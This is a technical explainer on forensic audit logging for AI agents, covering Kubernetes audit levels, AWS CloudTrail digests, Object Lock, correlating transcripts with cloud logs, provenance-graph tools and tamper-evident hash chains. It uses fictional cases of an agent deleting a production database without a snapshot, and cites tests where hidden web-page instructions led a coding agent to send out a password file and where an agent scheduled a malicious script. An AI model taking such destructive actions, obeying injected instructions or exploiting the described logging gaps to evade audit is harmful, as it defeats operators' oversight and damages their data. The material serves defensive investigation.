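Kubernetes has no default audit policy. The API server writes no audit log until someone supplies a policy, so the security company Trend Micro's instructions for collecting audit logs on K3s start with creating the policy file. Kubo blames the "default" policy for the missing content, but someone had probably chosen the Metadata level, as many teams do to save storage, or copied it from an example.

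To capture the missing content, the team points to a procedure from Rancher, whose software manages K3s clusters. The procedure installs an audit policy on the machines that run the API server and raises the audit level to RequestResponse. Separate service accounts would fix the shared name. Both changes affect only future events, so neither can recover what the agent did in this case.

The team also complained that the log didn't show what the agent was trying to do. No audit level would have recorded that, because a request to the API server doesn't include the agent's reasons. Two months earlier, Kubo's *Your AI Agent Is Running on K3s, But You Have No Idea* (2026) had proposed OpenTelemetry traces for this purpose.

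The account is one vendor's report about itself and mentions the company's own agent platform, so it may be partly marketing. The technical explanation is still plausible because, according to the official documentation, the Metadata level omits the content of requests. A team can check whether it has the same problem by having an agent change one harmless setting, then searching the log for the new value and the run that set it.

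## AWS CloudTrail and write-once storage

The command that deleted the shop's database went to the cloud provider, so the cloud trail is the record to consult. CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), records calls to AWS's interfaces, whether they come from a person at the web console, a program or an agent. The shop can choose which events to keep and where to keep them, but AWS writes the entries.

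According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, every account has an Event history that holds the past 90 days of administrative events, and changes to the customer's logging settings don't affect it. To keep events for longer, the customer creates a trail, a setting that makes CloudTrail deliver log files to a bucket (a container for files) in S3, AWS's storage service. An event typically arrives about five minutes after the call, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. If CloudTrail can't reach the bucket, it keeps trying for 30 days. The absence of a deletion record in the bucket at 14:34 therefore doesn't show whether a deletion command was sent at 14:32.

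### Management events and data events

In CloudTrail, management events are operations that manage a resource, such as creating a bucket, changing permissions or deleting a whole database. Data events are operations on a resource's contents, such as reading one file in a bucket or deleting one item from a table. Trails record management events by default, but record data events only if the customer selects them and pays extra, as AWS's *Logging data events* explains.

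The amount of damage doesn't affect this classification. Suppose the shop kept its orders in DynamoDB, an AWS database that programs use through AWS's interface. Deleting the table would create a management event, but an agent could cause the same loss by deleting the orders one at a time, and those deletions would be data events, which a trail with default settings doesn't record. If the agent sent SQL commands over a direct connection to a database, CloudTrail wouldn't record them under any setting, and the shop would need the database's own log.

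A default trail also omits much of what an agent reads. It logs management events, which don't include reads or writes of individual S3 files, so it can't show whether the agent opened the outdated documentation page if the shop stored that page in a bucket. AWS also classes activity on parts of its own agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, including the browser, the code interpreter and the agent's memory, as data events, which a default trail doesn't log.

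### Reading the event for the deletion

If the shop's database ran on RDS, AWS's service for conventional databases, the event for step 14 might look like this, shortened and set out for reading:

```
eventTime:            2026-09-14 14:32:08 UTC
eventSource:          rds.amazonaws.com
eventName:            DeleteDBInstance
userIdentity:
  type:               AssumedRole
  arn:                arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/
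                      repair-agent/repair-payments-0412
  sourceIdentity:     mira@shop.example
requestParameters:
  database:           orders-live
  skipFinalSnapshot:  true
responseElements:
  status:             deleting
errorCode:            (absent)
eventID:              8c1e6f02-57ab-4d39-b1c4-2e90a7d3f615
```

**userIdentity** describes the credentials used to make the call. "AssumedRole" means that the caller used temporary credentials for a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Here the role is repair-agent.

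**The session name** is the last part of the arn, AWS's standard format for naming a resource or identity. The program that takes on the role supplies it. The shop's harness used the run's name, repair-payments-0412, so the event identifies one run even if twenty agents share the role. A fixed name such as "agent" would not distinguish the runs, and the shop would have the same problem as the Kubo team.

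**sourceIdentity** gives the original user behind the role. It appears only if an administrator has configured it. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, CloudTrail also logs it when a program uses one role to assume another. In this example the harness supplied Mira's address, so the field is only as reliable as the harness.

**eventName** and **requestParameters** give the action and its arguments. The parameters include the database's name even if the shop's telemetry left out tool arguments, as OpenTelemetry does by default. They also show that the agent declined a final copy of the database, so the shop knows to look for older backups. CloudTrail normally omits the parameters if they exceed 100 KB, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

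**errorCode** appears if the request returns an error, with a message describing the failure, such as a refused permission. A missing **errorCode** doesn't prove that the request succeeded, because some AWS services report errors in **responseElements** instead. Here **responseElements** contains "deleting", so AWS had accepted the request but not yet finished the work.

CloudTrail can also deliver an event late, or correct a logged event that had a missing or wrong field. An addendum gives the reason and, for a correction, the original event's identifier. An investigator who copied the logs on the day of the incident should therefore check later files for late events and corrections.

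### How CloudTrail makes changes detectable

Anyone with sufficient rights over the bucket could edit a log file after delivery. CloudTrail's log file validation makes such edits detectable. It is on by default for trails that customers create in the web console, while the command-line tool requires an option, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. The process has four steps:

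1. CloudTrail computes a hash of each log file with SHA-256, a standard hash procedure.
2. Every hour it delivers a digest file. The digest lists the log files delivered in that hour, with the hash of each and the times of its oldest and newest events.
3. The digest also contains the location, hash and signature of the previous digest, so the digests form a hash chain.
4. CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key that AWS holds and stores the signature in the digest's metadata, outside the file itself.

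The signature covers more than the digest's contents. Writing *n* for the current digest and *n* − 1 for the one before, AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives this construction, where the commas separate the joined pieces of text:

```
signature(n) = Sign(private key,
                    [end time(n), storage path(n),
                     SHA-256(digest n), signature(n-1)])
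```

Each signature includes the previous one, so replacing an old digest would mean signing every later digest again with AWS's key. The shop doesn't have that key, so it can't replace an old digest and still produce a chain that verifies. In the experiment with aider, by contrast, the harness that built the hash chain also wrote the false records.

CloudTrail delivers a signed digest even for an hour with no activity. A digest that lists no log files is evidence that CloudTrail delivered none in that hour. Without it, an investigator couldn't tell an hour with no activity from one whose log files had disappeared.

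To check the logs for a chosen period, the shop runs the validate-logs command. The command starts with the newest digest and confirms that it is stored at the location written inside it. It then verifies the digest's signature with AWS's public key and checks every listed log file in the bucket against its recorded hash. It repeats these steps for each earlier digest until it reaches the start of the period or the chain ends. CloudTrail lists log files that it processes late in separate backfill digests, which form their own chain. The command checks that chain last.

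The command works only on files in their original location. An investigator who has downloaded the logs to a laptop needs a separate tool that follows AWS's published format.

### Three log files, one altered and one deleted

Suppose that CloudTrail delivered three log files between 14:00 and 15:00 on the day of the incident. The first holds the agent's request for a list of databases, the second holds the deletion and the third holds what happened afterwards. A week later, somebody edits the second file so that it names the test database, and deletes the third. With the option to show every result, validate-logs would report roughly this:

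```
Digest file  ...20260914T150000Z.json.gz  valid
Log file     ...20260914T1425Z.json.gz    valid
Log file     ...20260914T1435Z.json.gz    INVALID: hash value doesn't match
Log file     ...20260914T1450Z.json.gz    INVALID: not found

1/1 digest files valid
1/3 log files valid, 2/3 log files INVALID
```

AWS defines the first error to mean that the file changed after CloudTrail delivered it. The error doesn't show who changed the file or what it used to contain. The digest still lists the missing file's name, its hash and the period its events covered, so the shop knows that the file existed and roughly when the lost events happened.

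The hashes also help with recovery. If another team had copied the log files to a backup, the shop could hash the backup of the second file and compare the result with the hash in the digest. A match would show that the backup is identical to the original. The shop could also look up management events in the Event history for 90 days after they occur.

Editing the digest as well wouldn't hide the change, because the command would report that the digest's signature had failed. The shop would also be unable to verify even the untouched first file, since, according to AWS, nobody can draw conclusions from the log files listed in a digest whose signature fails.

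A clean result covers only the files that a digest lists, because the command ignores any others in the bucket. To rely on a particular file, an investigator should display every result and confirm that the file is among them. If someone turns validation off and on again, CloudTrail starts a new chain and never creates digests for files delivered while it was off. The break is visible because the new chain's first digest has empty fields where the link to its predecessor should be. A break can have an innocent cause, and AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* warns that delivery problems can make a chain look broken for a time.

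AWS says it is "computationally unfeasible to modify, delete or forge CloudTrail log files without detection". The claim is mathematically fair as long as AWS's key stays secret. But someone has to run the check to detect tampering, and if an organization first does so six months later, the original log file may be gone.

### Object Lock in governance and compliance mode

S3 Object Lock is AWS's write-once storage, and it can keep the original from disappearing. It works on versions. In a bucket with versioning switched on, saving a file under an existing name creates a new version and leaves the old one in place. Object Lock then prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a particular version until a set date. It has two modes, which differ in whom they restrain:

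| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delete a locked version early | Users with a special bypass permission | Nobody, including the root user, who has full control of the account |
| Who can shorten the period | Users with the same permission | Nobody |
| Who can extend the period | Users who may set retention periods | Users who may set retention periods |
| Remaining way out | The bypass | Deleting the entire AWS account |

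A request to bypass a governance-mode lock must include an explicit override, but S3's web console adds it by default, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*. An administrator with the bypass permission could therefore delete a locked log in the console without any extra step. Governance mode is suitable for guarding against mistakes and for testing a retention period. The shop needs compliance mode if its own administrators might have a reason to remove evidence.

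Neither mode prevents someone from adding a new version of a file, and an ordinary delete request still appears to succeed. S3 returns a success code and places a delete marker on top of the locked version, so the file looks absent even though that version remains. S3 refuses a delete request only if it specifies the locked version. Investigators who see a successful delete command in an agent's transcript therefore can't conclude that the log file is gone.

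In the three-file example, with a lock in place, the edit would have created a second version and the deletion would have added a delete marker. The validation command would presumably still report both files as invalid, because it checks the current versions. But the shop could retrieve the older versions and use the hashes in the digest to confirm that they were the originals. The lock also protects the newest log files before the hourly digest arrives, when no signed hash of them exists yet.

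A retention period can end during an inquiry. A legal hold locks a version with no end date, but any user with permission to manage legal holds can remove it. Object Lock also offers variable retention, in which the retention period starts only when somebody releases a hold, for example once the customers' claims are settled.

If the harness accidentally stores customers' addresses in a transcript locked in compliance mode, the shop can't remove them until the retention period ends. AWS therefore advises customers to redact personal data before a log reaches storage.

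### Keeping the logs in another account

An agent with administrator rights in the shop's main account might be able to stop a trail or change its settings. AWS warns that anyone with its full-access policy for CloudTrail can disable the account's most important auditing functions, and recommends giving that policy to as few people as possible.

It also recommends a separate account used only as a log archive. A company with several AWS accounts can group them into an organisation and create one trail for all of them from the management account. The member accounts can see this trail but can't modify or delete it, and by default they have no access to its log files. If the agent works in a member account, neither the agent nor an intruder with its credentials could turn off the trail or edit its files.

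The people who run the management account and the archive could still delete the log files, unless the files are locked in compliance mode. Even then, they could stop future recording. A separate account therefore protects the shop against its agents and most of its staff, but it gives customers or a court much less protection against the shop, because the shop controls every account.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

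Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure also record administrative actions automatically and leave most access to data unrecorded until the customer asks for it:

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Event history of management events, for 90 days | Admin Activity logs, for 400 days | Activity log, mainly of changes to resources, for 90 days |
| Usually off by default | Data events | Data Access logs, except for the data warehouse BigQuery | Resource logs, which cover operations inside a resource |
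| Who can disable it | Nobody can switch off the Event history. Administrators can stop a trail. | Nobody can switch off Admin Activity logs. Administrators can switch off most Data Access logs. | Nobody can switch off the Activity log. Administrators can remove the settings that collect resource logs. |
| How to lock retention | Object Lock on the bucket | An irreversible lock on the log bucket | A locked retention policy on the storage that receives exported logs |

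The retention periods differ enough to affect an inquiry. If the shop had not set up longer storage and first examined the deletion six months later, Google's administrative log would still contain it, but the automatic records at AWS and Azure would have expired. If an agent read or changed individual records, whether any of the three services has a record of it depends largely on choices the customer made before the incident.

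### What the operator still decides

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide for companies that build agents, recommends Object Lock in compliance mode for the most important logs. Its stated goal is an immutable and tamper-evident audit trail that provides "a trustworthy record" for regulators. But Object Lock protects whatever the operator puts in the bucket, so if the shop's harness writes a false transcript, the lock will preserve it for seven years.

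The objection is weaker against CloudTrail because AWS writes the entries, so the shop can't have the deletion of orders-live recorded as the deletion of a test database. But the shop can choose which kinds of event its trail keeps, and companies keep fewer for ordinary reasons such as cost. AWS's *ACCT.07 Deliver CloudTrail logs to a protected S3 bucket* recommends selecting write events for production systems, to avoid a large volume of read events from AWS's encryption-key service. A trail that kept only write events would include the agent's deletion but not its earlier request for a list of databases, and that request might explain how it picked the wrong name.

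Locks and signatures can't reveal such an omission. A digest covers the log files that CloudTrail delivered, and those files don't contain events that the shop never selected. Two histories that differ only in unselected events produce the same trail, as in the proof by Zhao and colleagues.

An investigator can still find out what the trail was set to record. Changes to a trail's settings are management events, which stay in the Event history for 90 days. If an administrator had stopped recording data events on the morning of the incident, the history would show the change and the identity that made it. If nobody ever changed the default, there is no such event, so the shop should save the trail's configuration along with its logs. Anyone who receives the logs as evidence should ask for the configuration, because a lack of file deletions in the trail supports the shop's account only if the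 trail was recording deletions at the time.

The shop has little control over whether the deletion of a whole database is recorded. AWS logs the event by default and keeps it in the Event history for 90 days, whatever the shop does to its trail. A locked copy of the event with a valid digest is strong evidence even against the shop, and the lock mainly serves to preserve it beyond those 90 days. Evidence of which files the agent read and which individual records it changed depends on what the shop chose in advance to log. Write-once storage preserves these log entries equally well, but it gives an outsider no further reason to believe that they are complete or true.

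## One agent action followed through three logs

To trace a CloudTrail event back to the request behind it, an investigator has to match it with entries in the transcript and the Kubernetes audit log. A different program writes each log, so the logs have few values in common.

This example and all its values are fictional. A shop runs its cluster on EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service. Mira asks an agent to delete customer-order exports that have passed their retention date. The agent works in its own pod, while the harness runs on a separate server. The agent reads a Kubernetes secret to learn which bucket holds the exports, takes on a cloud role and deletes one file.

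The transcript, shortened like the other two logs:

```
run:          tidy-exports-0518
trace ID:     7c1e0b6d52a94f38b0e4d1967fa3c285
pod:          tidy-exports-0518-x7k2p

step 6
  called:     2026-09-21 09:12:07.4 UTC
  tool call:  kubectl get secret export-store -n shop -o yaml
  returned:   2026-09-21 09:12:08.0 UTC
  result:     bucket = shop-exports, password = [redacted]

step 7
  called:     2026-09-21 09:12:13.9 UTC
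  tool call:  aws s3api delete-object --bucket shop-exports
              --key 2025/orders-07.csv
  returned:   2026-09-21 09:12:15.1 UTC
  result:     exit code 0
```

The Kubernetes audit log:

```
received:       2026-09-21 09:12:04.0 UTC
verb:           get
objectRef:      secret "export-store" in namespace "shop"
user:           system:serviceaccount:agents:tidy-agent
pod-name:       tidy-exports-0518-x7k2p
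credential-id:  JTI=2d9b6c14-83fe-4a57-9e02-c1f7705ab3e8
responseStatus: Success (code 200)
```

CloudTrail:

```
eventTime:      2026-09-21 09:12:10 UTC
eventName:      AssumeRole
invokedBy:      pods.eks.amazonaws.com
role:           tidy-agent-role
session name:   eks-shop-prod-tidy-expor-5b1e0c72
tags:           kubernetes-service-account = tidy-agent
                kubernetes-pod-name = tidy-exports-0518-x7k2p
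issued key ID:  ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2K4T9WD

eventTime:      2026-09-21 09:12:11 UTC
eventName:      DeleteObject
role:           tidy-agent-role
session name:   eks-shop-prod-tidy-expor-5b1e0c72
access key ID:  ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2K4T9WD
bucket, key:    shop-exports, 2025/orders-07.csv
```

The transcript doesn't show the agent assuming the role, because the AWS command-line tool fetched temporary credentials by itself when the agent ran the delete command. The Kubernetes log has no entry for the deletion because the request went straight to AWS. CloudTrail has an entry only because the shop had chosen to record data events for this bucket.

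### From the deletion back to the run

An investigator who starts with the missing file can work backwards:

1. The DeleteObject event contains the ID of the access key that the caller used.
2. The AssumeRole event with the same key ID shows that AWS issued the key for the pod tidy-exports-0518-x7k2p.
3. The audit log shows that this pod read the secret export-store a few seconds earlier.
4. The harness saved the pod's name with the transcript, which identifies the run. Step 7 names the same bucket and file as the DeleteObject event.

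The first two steps follow a method from Mitiga's *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024), a technical article by a cloud security company. They work because AWS logs the ID of the key it issues, though not the secret part of the key. The last step shows why the agent read the secret. The other two logs contain a read followed by a deletion, and only the transcript shows that the read supplied the bucket's name.

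The detail recorded in the second step depends on which of EKS's two methods gives the pod its role. With the older one, IAM Roles for Service Accounts, the role-assumption event is called AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity instead. It includes the pod's namespace and service account, and an identity provider that the investigator can match to a cluster. With EKS Pod Identity, which the shop uses, the event also includes the names of the cluster and the pod. AWS attaches six such tags to the session, including the pod's unique ID, and they carry over if the agent uses this role to assume another in a different account.

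Pod Identity lets an administrator add a session policy, which narrows what a pod may do with its role. According to AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity*, the administrator must then switch off the session tags. Without them, the event would lack the pod's full name. The company might have to rely on the session name, which Datadog Security Labs' *EKS Pod Identity deep dive* shows with only a shortened form of the pod's name.

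Neither the audit log nor CloudTrail has a field for the trace identifier, which would be the obvious value to write into all three logs, and Pod Identity doesn't accept custom tags. The shop therefore puts the run's name into the pod's name. A harness could also put the trace identifier into the client's user-agent string, which both logs store, but anyone with the credential could copy the identifier or leave it out.

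Kubernetes also gives each service account token its own identifier, the credential-id in the example. *KEP-4193*, the design document for this feature, explains that the API server logs the identifier when it issues the token and again for each request made with it. An administrator who notices strange requests can use the identifier to find the entry for when the token was issued and see who requested the token. If another token authorised that request, the administrator can trace that token the same way. The feature has been stable since version 1.32, but it helps only while the log still contains the entry for when the token was issued.

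### Clocks and late deliveries

CloudTrail records the agent deleting the file at 09:12:11, but the transcript records the model's tool call requesting the deletion later, at 09:12:13.9. The harness server's clock is probably fast, and the timestamps for the secret read show by how much.

By its own clock, the harness started the tool call at 09:12:07.4 and got the result at 09:12:08.0. The API server must have received that request between those two moments, but its clock showed 09:12:04.0 when the request arrived. The harness's clock was therefore between 3.4 and 4.0 seconds ahead of the API server's.

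With this correction, step 7 began between 09:12:09.9 and 09:12:10.5 and ended between 09:12:11.1 and 09:12:11.7. Both CloudTrail events now fit these times, even though CloudTrail gives only whole seconds. The calculation assumes the API server's clock agrees with CloudTrail's, which is reasonable because AWS runs both.

The entries also arrive at different times. Transcript entries usually arrive within seconds, while CloudTrail entries take about five minutes. If the shop's software compared the logs at 09:14, it would probably find step 7 in the transcript but no deletion in CloudTrail, and raise a false alarm. The shop could have the software wait 15 minutes before reporting a mismatch and check again the next day for late entries. The software should also match entries by when the event happened, not when the entry arrived.

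### When agents share a credential

If the shop had given all twenty agents one permanent access key instead of a role, CloudTrail would contain no AssumeRole event for the deletion, and every agent would have the same access key ID. The investigator would have only the time and the file's name to identify the agent.

Matching records by time alone is unreliable when the agents are busy. An investigator might search five seconds either side of the transcript's time, to allow for clock errors and slow commands. If the agents together delete 1,200 files an hour, or one every three seconds, that ten-second window contains more than three unrelated deletions on average. If the deletions come at random, there is only about a 4% chance that the window contains none.

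If exactly one transcript contains the file's name, the investigator can still match the deletion to that transcript. But if an agent runs a script that deletes every export older than a year, the file names may never appear in its transcript. If two agents ran such scripts at the same time, nobody could tell which of them deleted orders-07.csv. The investigator also couldn't rule out that a person with a copy of the key deleted it.

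A shared service account causes a milder version of this problem. With IAM Roles for Service Accounts, each pod normally gets its own temporary keys, so an investigator can separate the sessions, but the role-assumption events all show the same service account. Kubo's team had the same trouble in its Kubernetes log. Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving each agent a unique identity and a named owner, and recording which credentials belong to it.

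### When the logs disagree

A mismatch shows that at least one record is incomplete or wrong, or that the investigator joined the wrong entries, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

| Disagreement | Innocent causes | More serious readings | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud trail has an action that the transcript lacks | The harness crashed before saving the step. The shop keeps traces of only some runs. A script that the agent started earlier was still running. | Somebody removed the step, the agent acted outside the harness, or an intruder used its credentials. | The pod's name and source address in the role-assumption event, and whether neighbouring steps survive |
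| The transcript has an action that the cloud trail lacks | The command failed before it reached AWS. The event has not arrived. The trail doesn't record this kind of event. | The harness never ran the command, or somebody removed the log file. | The tool's result, the trail's settings and the digest files |
| Both have the action, with different arguments | A script or variable supplied the final value. The harness shortened or redacted the argument. | Somebody edited the transcript, or the harness ran a different command from the one it recorded. | The script's text, the file's history and the model provider's copy |
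| One tool call matches several cloud events | The AWS tool tried again after a timeout. One command acted on several files. | Another program used the same credentials. | Whether the events share a session and arguments, and how far apart they are |
| The cloud trail has the deletion but no role assumption | AWS logged the role assumption in another region. The agent used a permanent key. | Somebody removed the log file with the role assumption. | The logs of all regions and the type of access key |

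The region in the last row is easy to overlook. If a program requests a role through AWS's global address, AWS logs the request under its Northern Virginia region, wherever the program runs. An investigator who searched only the shop's home region would find the deletion but no record of how the agent got its credentials. Similarly, if an agent asks for a role in another account and AWS refuses, that other account's trail doesn't contain the attempt.

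Innocent causes tend to leave patterns. A crash usually removes the last steps of a transcript, so a single missing step between two surviving ones needs another explanation. Sampling removes whole runs. If the shop keeps traces of one run in ten, about nine in ten of its agents' cloud actions will have no matching trace, so one more unmatched action is weak evidence of tampering. Retries normally produce events with the same arguments a few seconds apart.

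The source address can help separate an agent from an intruder. Elastic's *AWS Lateral Movement from Kubernetes SA via AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, an investigation guide, treats an unfamiliar network or client as a possible sign that somebody is using a pod's token outside the cluster. It then directs the investigator to check the Kubernetes log from around the same time for secret reads, exec sessions and new permissions. An unfamiliar network can also have a harmless cause. Elastic's *AWS AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity from Kubernetes SA and External ASN* notes that some companies route outgoing traffic through another firm's security service, so AWS records that firm's address.

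### What independence is worth

Three matching logs are convincing only if it would be hard to falsify all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 0.1 probability of altering any one log unnoticed, and that the three attempts are independent. The probability of altering all three unnoticed is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Now suppose that one administrator can alter all three logs, and that an attacker takes over this administrator's account with a probability of 0.05. In that case all three logs fail at once. In the remaining 95% of cases, the earlier figure still applies:

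```
no shared administrator:       0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1             = 0.001
administrator of all three:    0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001         ≈ 0.051
administrator of only two:     0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001   ≈ 0.006
```

The shared administrator makes a joint failure about fifty times as likely. If the shop protected each log better and cut its failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01, the probability of a joint failure would barely change, staying at about 0.05. Taking one log out of the administrator's reach would lower it to about 0.006, even with each log's probability still at 0.1. CloudTrail is the obvious candidate, since its logs can be delivered to an archive account that somebody else runs.

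These figures apply only to facts that all three logs record, such as which pod was running under the service account tidy-agent that morning. The Kubernetes log doesn't contain the deletion of orders-07.csv. Only the other two logs record it, so the probability that both fail is 0.01 if they have separate administrators and about 0.06 if they share one.

Matching entries can also come from the same source. If the harness writes the transcript and also chooses the session name that appears in CloudTrail, a match between the two names isn't independent confirmation. The tags from Pod Identity are better evidence because EKS adds them.

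### What provenance graphs achieve in tests

An investigator who links a run to a pod, a key and a deleted file is building a small provenance graph. Its nodes are things like processes, files and network connections, and its links are events, such as a process writing a file. Researchers build these graphs automatically, usually from system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Several recent tools collect the calls with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel.

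*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to capture an agent's system calls and its normally encrypted exchanges with its model. The software links the two by tracking which process started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and searching the system calls for file names, web addresses or commands from that reply. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions got a coding agent to send a password file to an outside server. The software merged 521 events into 37 that covered the whole sequence, and a second model judged it a likely attack. The tool slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. *AgentSight* reports case studies but does not report how often the software linked the wrong events.

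A half-second window misses an action that happens an hour later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for tracing such delayed actions, which gives each new prompt a label in the kernel and passes the label to every process, file and network connection that the agent's actions affect. In the first test, an agent wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run hourly. The operating system later started the script in a process that the agent had not launched, but the label on the script's file still led back to the right exchange with the model. In the second test, the tool linked a session that planted an instruction in a file to a later session that followed it.

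Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they did not run a direct comparison. Their tool added at most 8% to the running time. They had not measured how often it creates false links or misses real ones, so the two successes show only that the method can work.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, repeated their test more often. An agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine then read it. Langfuse, which records what an agent program reports about itself, did not record that last step. The researchers ran each of Agent-Warden's two versions 30 times on each of two types of processor, and the tool reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs. It slowed the workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the result shows that the tool is consistent, but not that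 it can handle varied work.

When a process ends, Agent-Warden links it to the process that started it, even if no data passed between them. This keeps short-lived helper programs in the graph but can suggest an influence that never existed. The tool keeps its file labels only in memory, so a restart erases them. It also doesn't record prompts.

Inside a cluster, one request can set off many others. Franzil, Armani and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness*, found that creating one deployment produced on average 16 further log entries, often with no direct link to the first. Deleting three namespaces produced 408. They trained a model to recognise which kind of action had caused each entry. It scored about 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no errors, but its accuracy fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 on a part of the data with many rarely used types of object.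 Such a model may therefore group entries badly when an agent does something unusual. All the data came from one cluster of three machines.

How a tool handles unmatched entries also matters. *KubeGuard* (2025), a system for tightening a cluster's security settings, matches system-call records to the cluster's services by comparing text such as program paths and network addresses. It discards records that match no known service. This saves space when the goal is better settings, but an investigator may be looking for a process that belongs to no known service.

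Finding an attack in a graph is harder than tracing a known deletion. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading detection systems on data from a large technology company's customers. On two real attacks, the systems averaged 61% and 57% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfectly separating harmful from harmless activity scores 100%. When ordinary activity kept changing, three of the systems raised false alarms on more than 23% of harmless items. Agents vary their behaviour from run to run, so they may well cause the same problem. An investigator who already knows which file is missing avoids much of this problem by starting from that file.

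None of these teams tested joining records from a transcript, a cluster's audit log and a cloud trail. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey published in June 2026, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from an agent's evidence to its actions. The descriptions it reviewed also did not establish that anyone could detect later changes to the traces, and a provenance graph built from altered entries may look as coherent as one built from unaltered entries.

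## Certificate Transparency and the mathematics of tamper-evident logs

Joining several logs is only useful if nobody altered them first. A hash chain, such as the signed one that CloudTrail's digest files form, works the previous hash into each new one:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || e(i) )
```

Here e(i) is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so h(0) is a fixed value that everybody knows.

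Suppose the shop's harness chains four entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters:

```

h(0) = 0000
e(1) = 14:21  deleted deployment payments     h(1) = 7a1c
e(2) = 14:32  deleted database orders-live    h(2) = c94e
e(3) = 14:36  restarted payments              h(3) = 1b07
e(4) = 14:40  reported the repair finished    h(4) = e3d8
```

To check an entry, an auditor joins it to the stored hash of the entry before, hashes the result and compares it with the entry's own stored hash. Somebody now edits entry 2 so that it names orders-test. The check of entry 2 fails, because the edited text gives 58f2 where the log has c94e. If the editor also replaces c94e with 58f2, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because the harness had computed its hash from c94e. Each repair moves the failure one entry along:

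| What the editor changes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 only | passes | **fails** | passes | passes |
| Entry 2 and h(2) | passes | passes | **fails** | passes |
| Entry 2, h(2) and h(3) | passes | passes | passes | **fails** |
| Entry 2, h(2), h(3) and h(4) | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Anyone who controls the whole file can quickly rebuild the chain, even for a long log. The chain also doesn't protect against deletions from its end. If someone removes entries 3 and 4 and their hashes, the first two entries still form a valid chain.

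A witness, meaning a party outside the log keeper's control, remedies both weaknesses by storing the number of entries and the latest hash, here 4 and e3d8. A rebuilt chain ends in a different hash, and a shortened one has too few entries. The witness has to store only the latest count and hash however long the log grows, but it can't verify entries added since its last update.

### Keys that the machine erases

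A machine may have to log for hours without contact with a witness, and an intruder may take it over in the meantime. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a property they called forward integrity: a break-in today should not let the intruder rewrite yesterday's entries unnoticed. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve it with a hash chain and a secret key that changes after every entry:

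```
tag(i)  = MAC( K(i), h(i) )
K(i+1)  = H( K(i) ),  then erase K(i)
```

A MAC (message authentication code) is a kind of keyed hash. The machine shares the first key with a trusted computer elsewhere, which can compute every later key and check every tag. Because H is one-way, somebody who finds K(5) can't compute K(4) from it.

If an intruder takes over the shop's machine just after it has logged entry 4, the only key in memory is K(5). The intruder can edit entry 2 and rebuild the hashes, but can't produce matching tags for entries 2, 3 or 4. Entry 4 is protected only if the machine erased K(4) before the intruder arrived.

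The intruder can still write anything from entry 5 onwards, with valid tags. They can also delete entries, or the whole file. Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that doing so takes hardware such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. But the trusted computer will detect a deletion when it next receives the log. The intruder can't replace entry 3, or close the log properly after entry 2, because either would need the erased K(3).

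Schneier and Kelsey designed this for machines with poor connections, such as electronic wallets. They write that a machine with a fast, reliable link to a trusted computer can simply send each entry there at once. The shop's servers probably have such a link, so the changing key would mainly protect entries in the short time before they leave the machine.

Forward integrity also assumes that the log keeper is honest until the break-in. Anyone who holds the first key can forge all the tags, so if the shop keeps that key, the tags don't protect its customers from the shop.

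### Proofs from a Merkle tree

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, start from a log keeper that nobody trusts at any time. A hash chain with a witness can handle such a keeper, but checking is slow, because an auditor has to work through every entry between the one in question and the latest hash. They use a Merkle tree instead, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it:

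```
                    root
               /            \
        N1-4                    N5-8
      /      \                /      \
  N1-2        N3-4        N5-6        N7-8
 /    \      /    \      /    \      /    \
N1    N2    N3    N4    N5    N6    N7    N8
```

N3 is the hash of entry 3, N3-4 is H(N3 || N4), and so on up to the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

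To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper hands over the entry and three hashes: N4, N1-2 and N5-8. The auditor already has the root and computes:

```
N3    = H( entry 3 )
N3-4  = H( N3 || N4 )
N1-4  = H( N1-2 || N3-4 )
root  = H( N1-4 || N5-8 )
```

If the last line matches the root, the entry is in the log at that position. The hashes supplied to the auditor form an inclusion proof, and the auditor never sees the other seven entries. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach put the evidence from a hash chain at 800 MB and their own proof at 3 KB.

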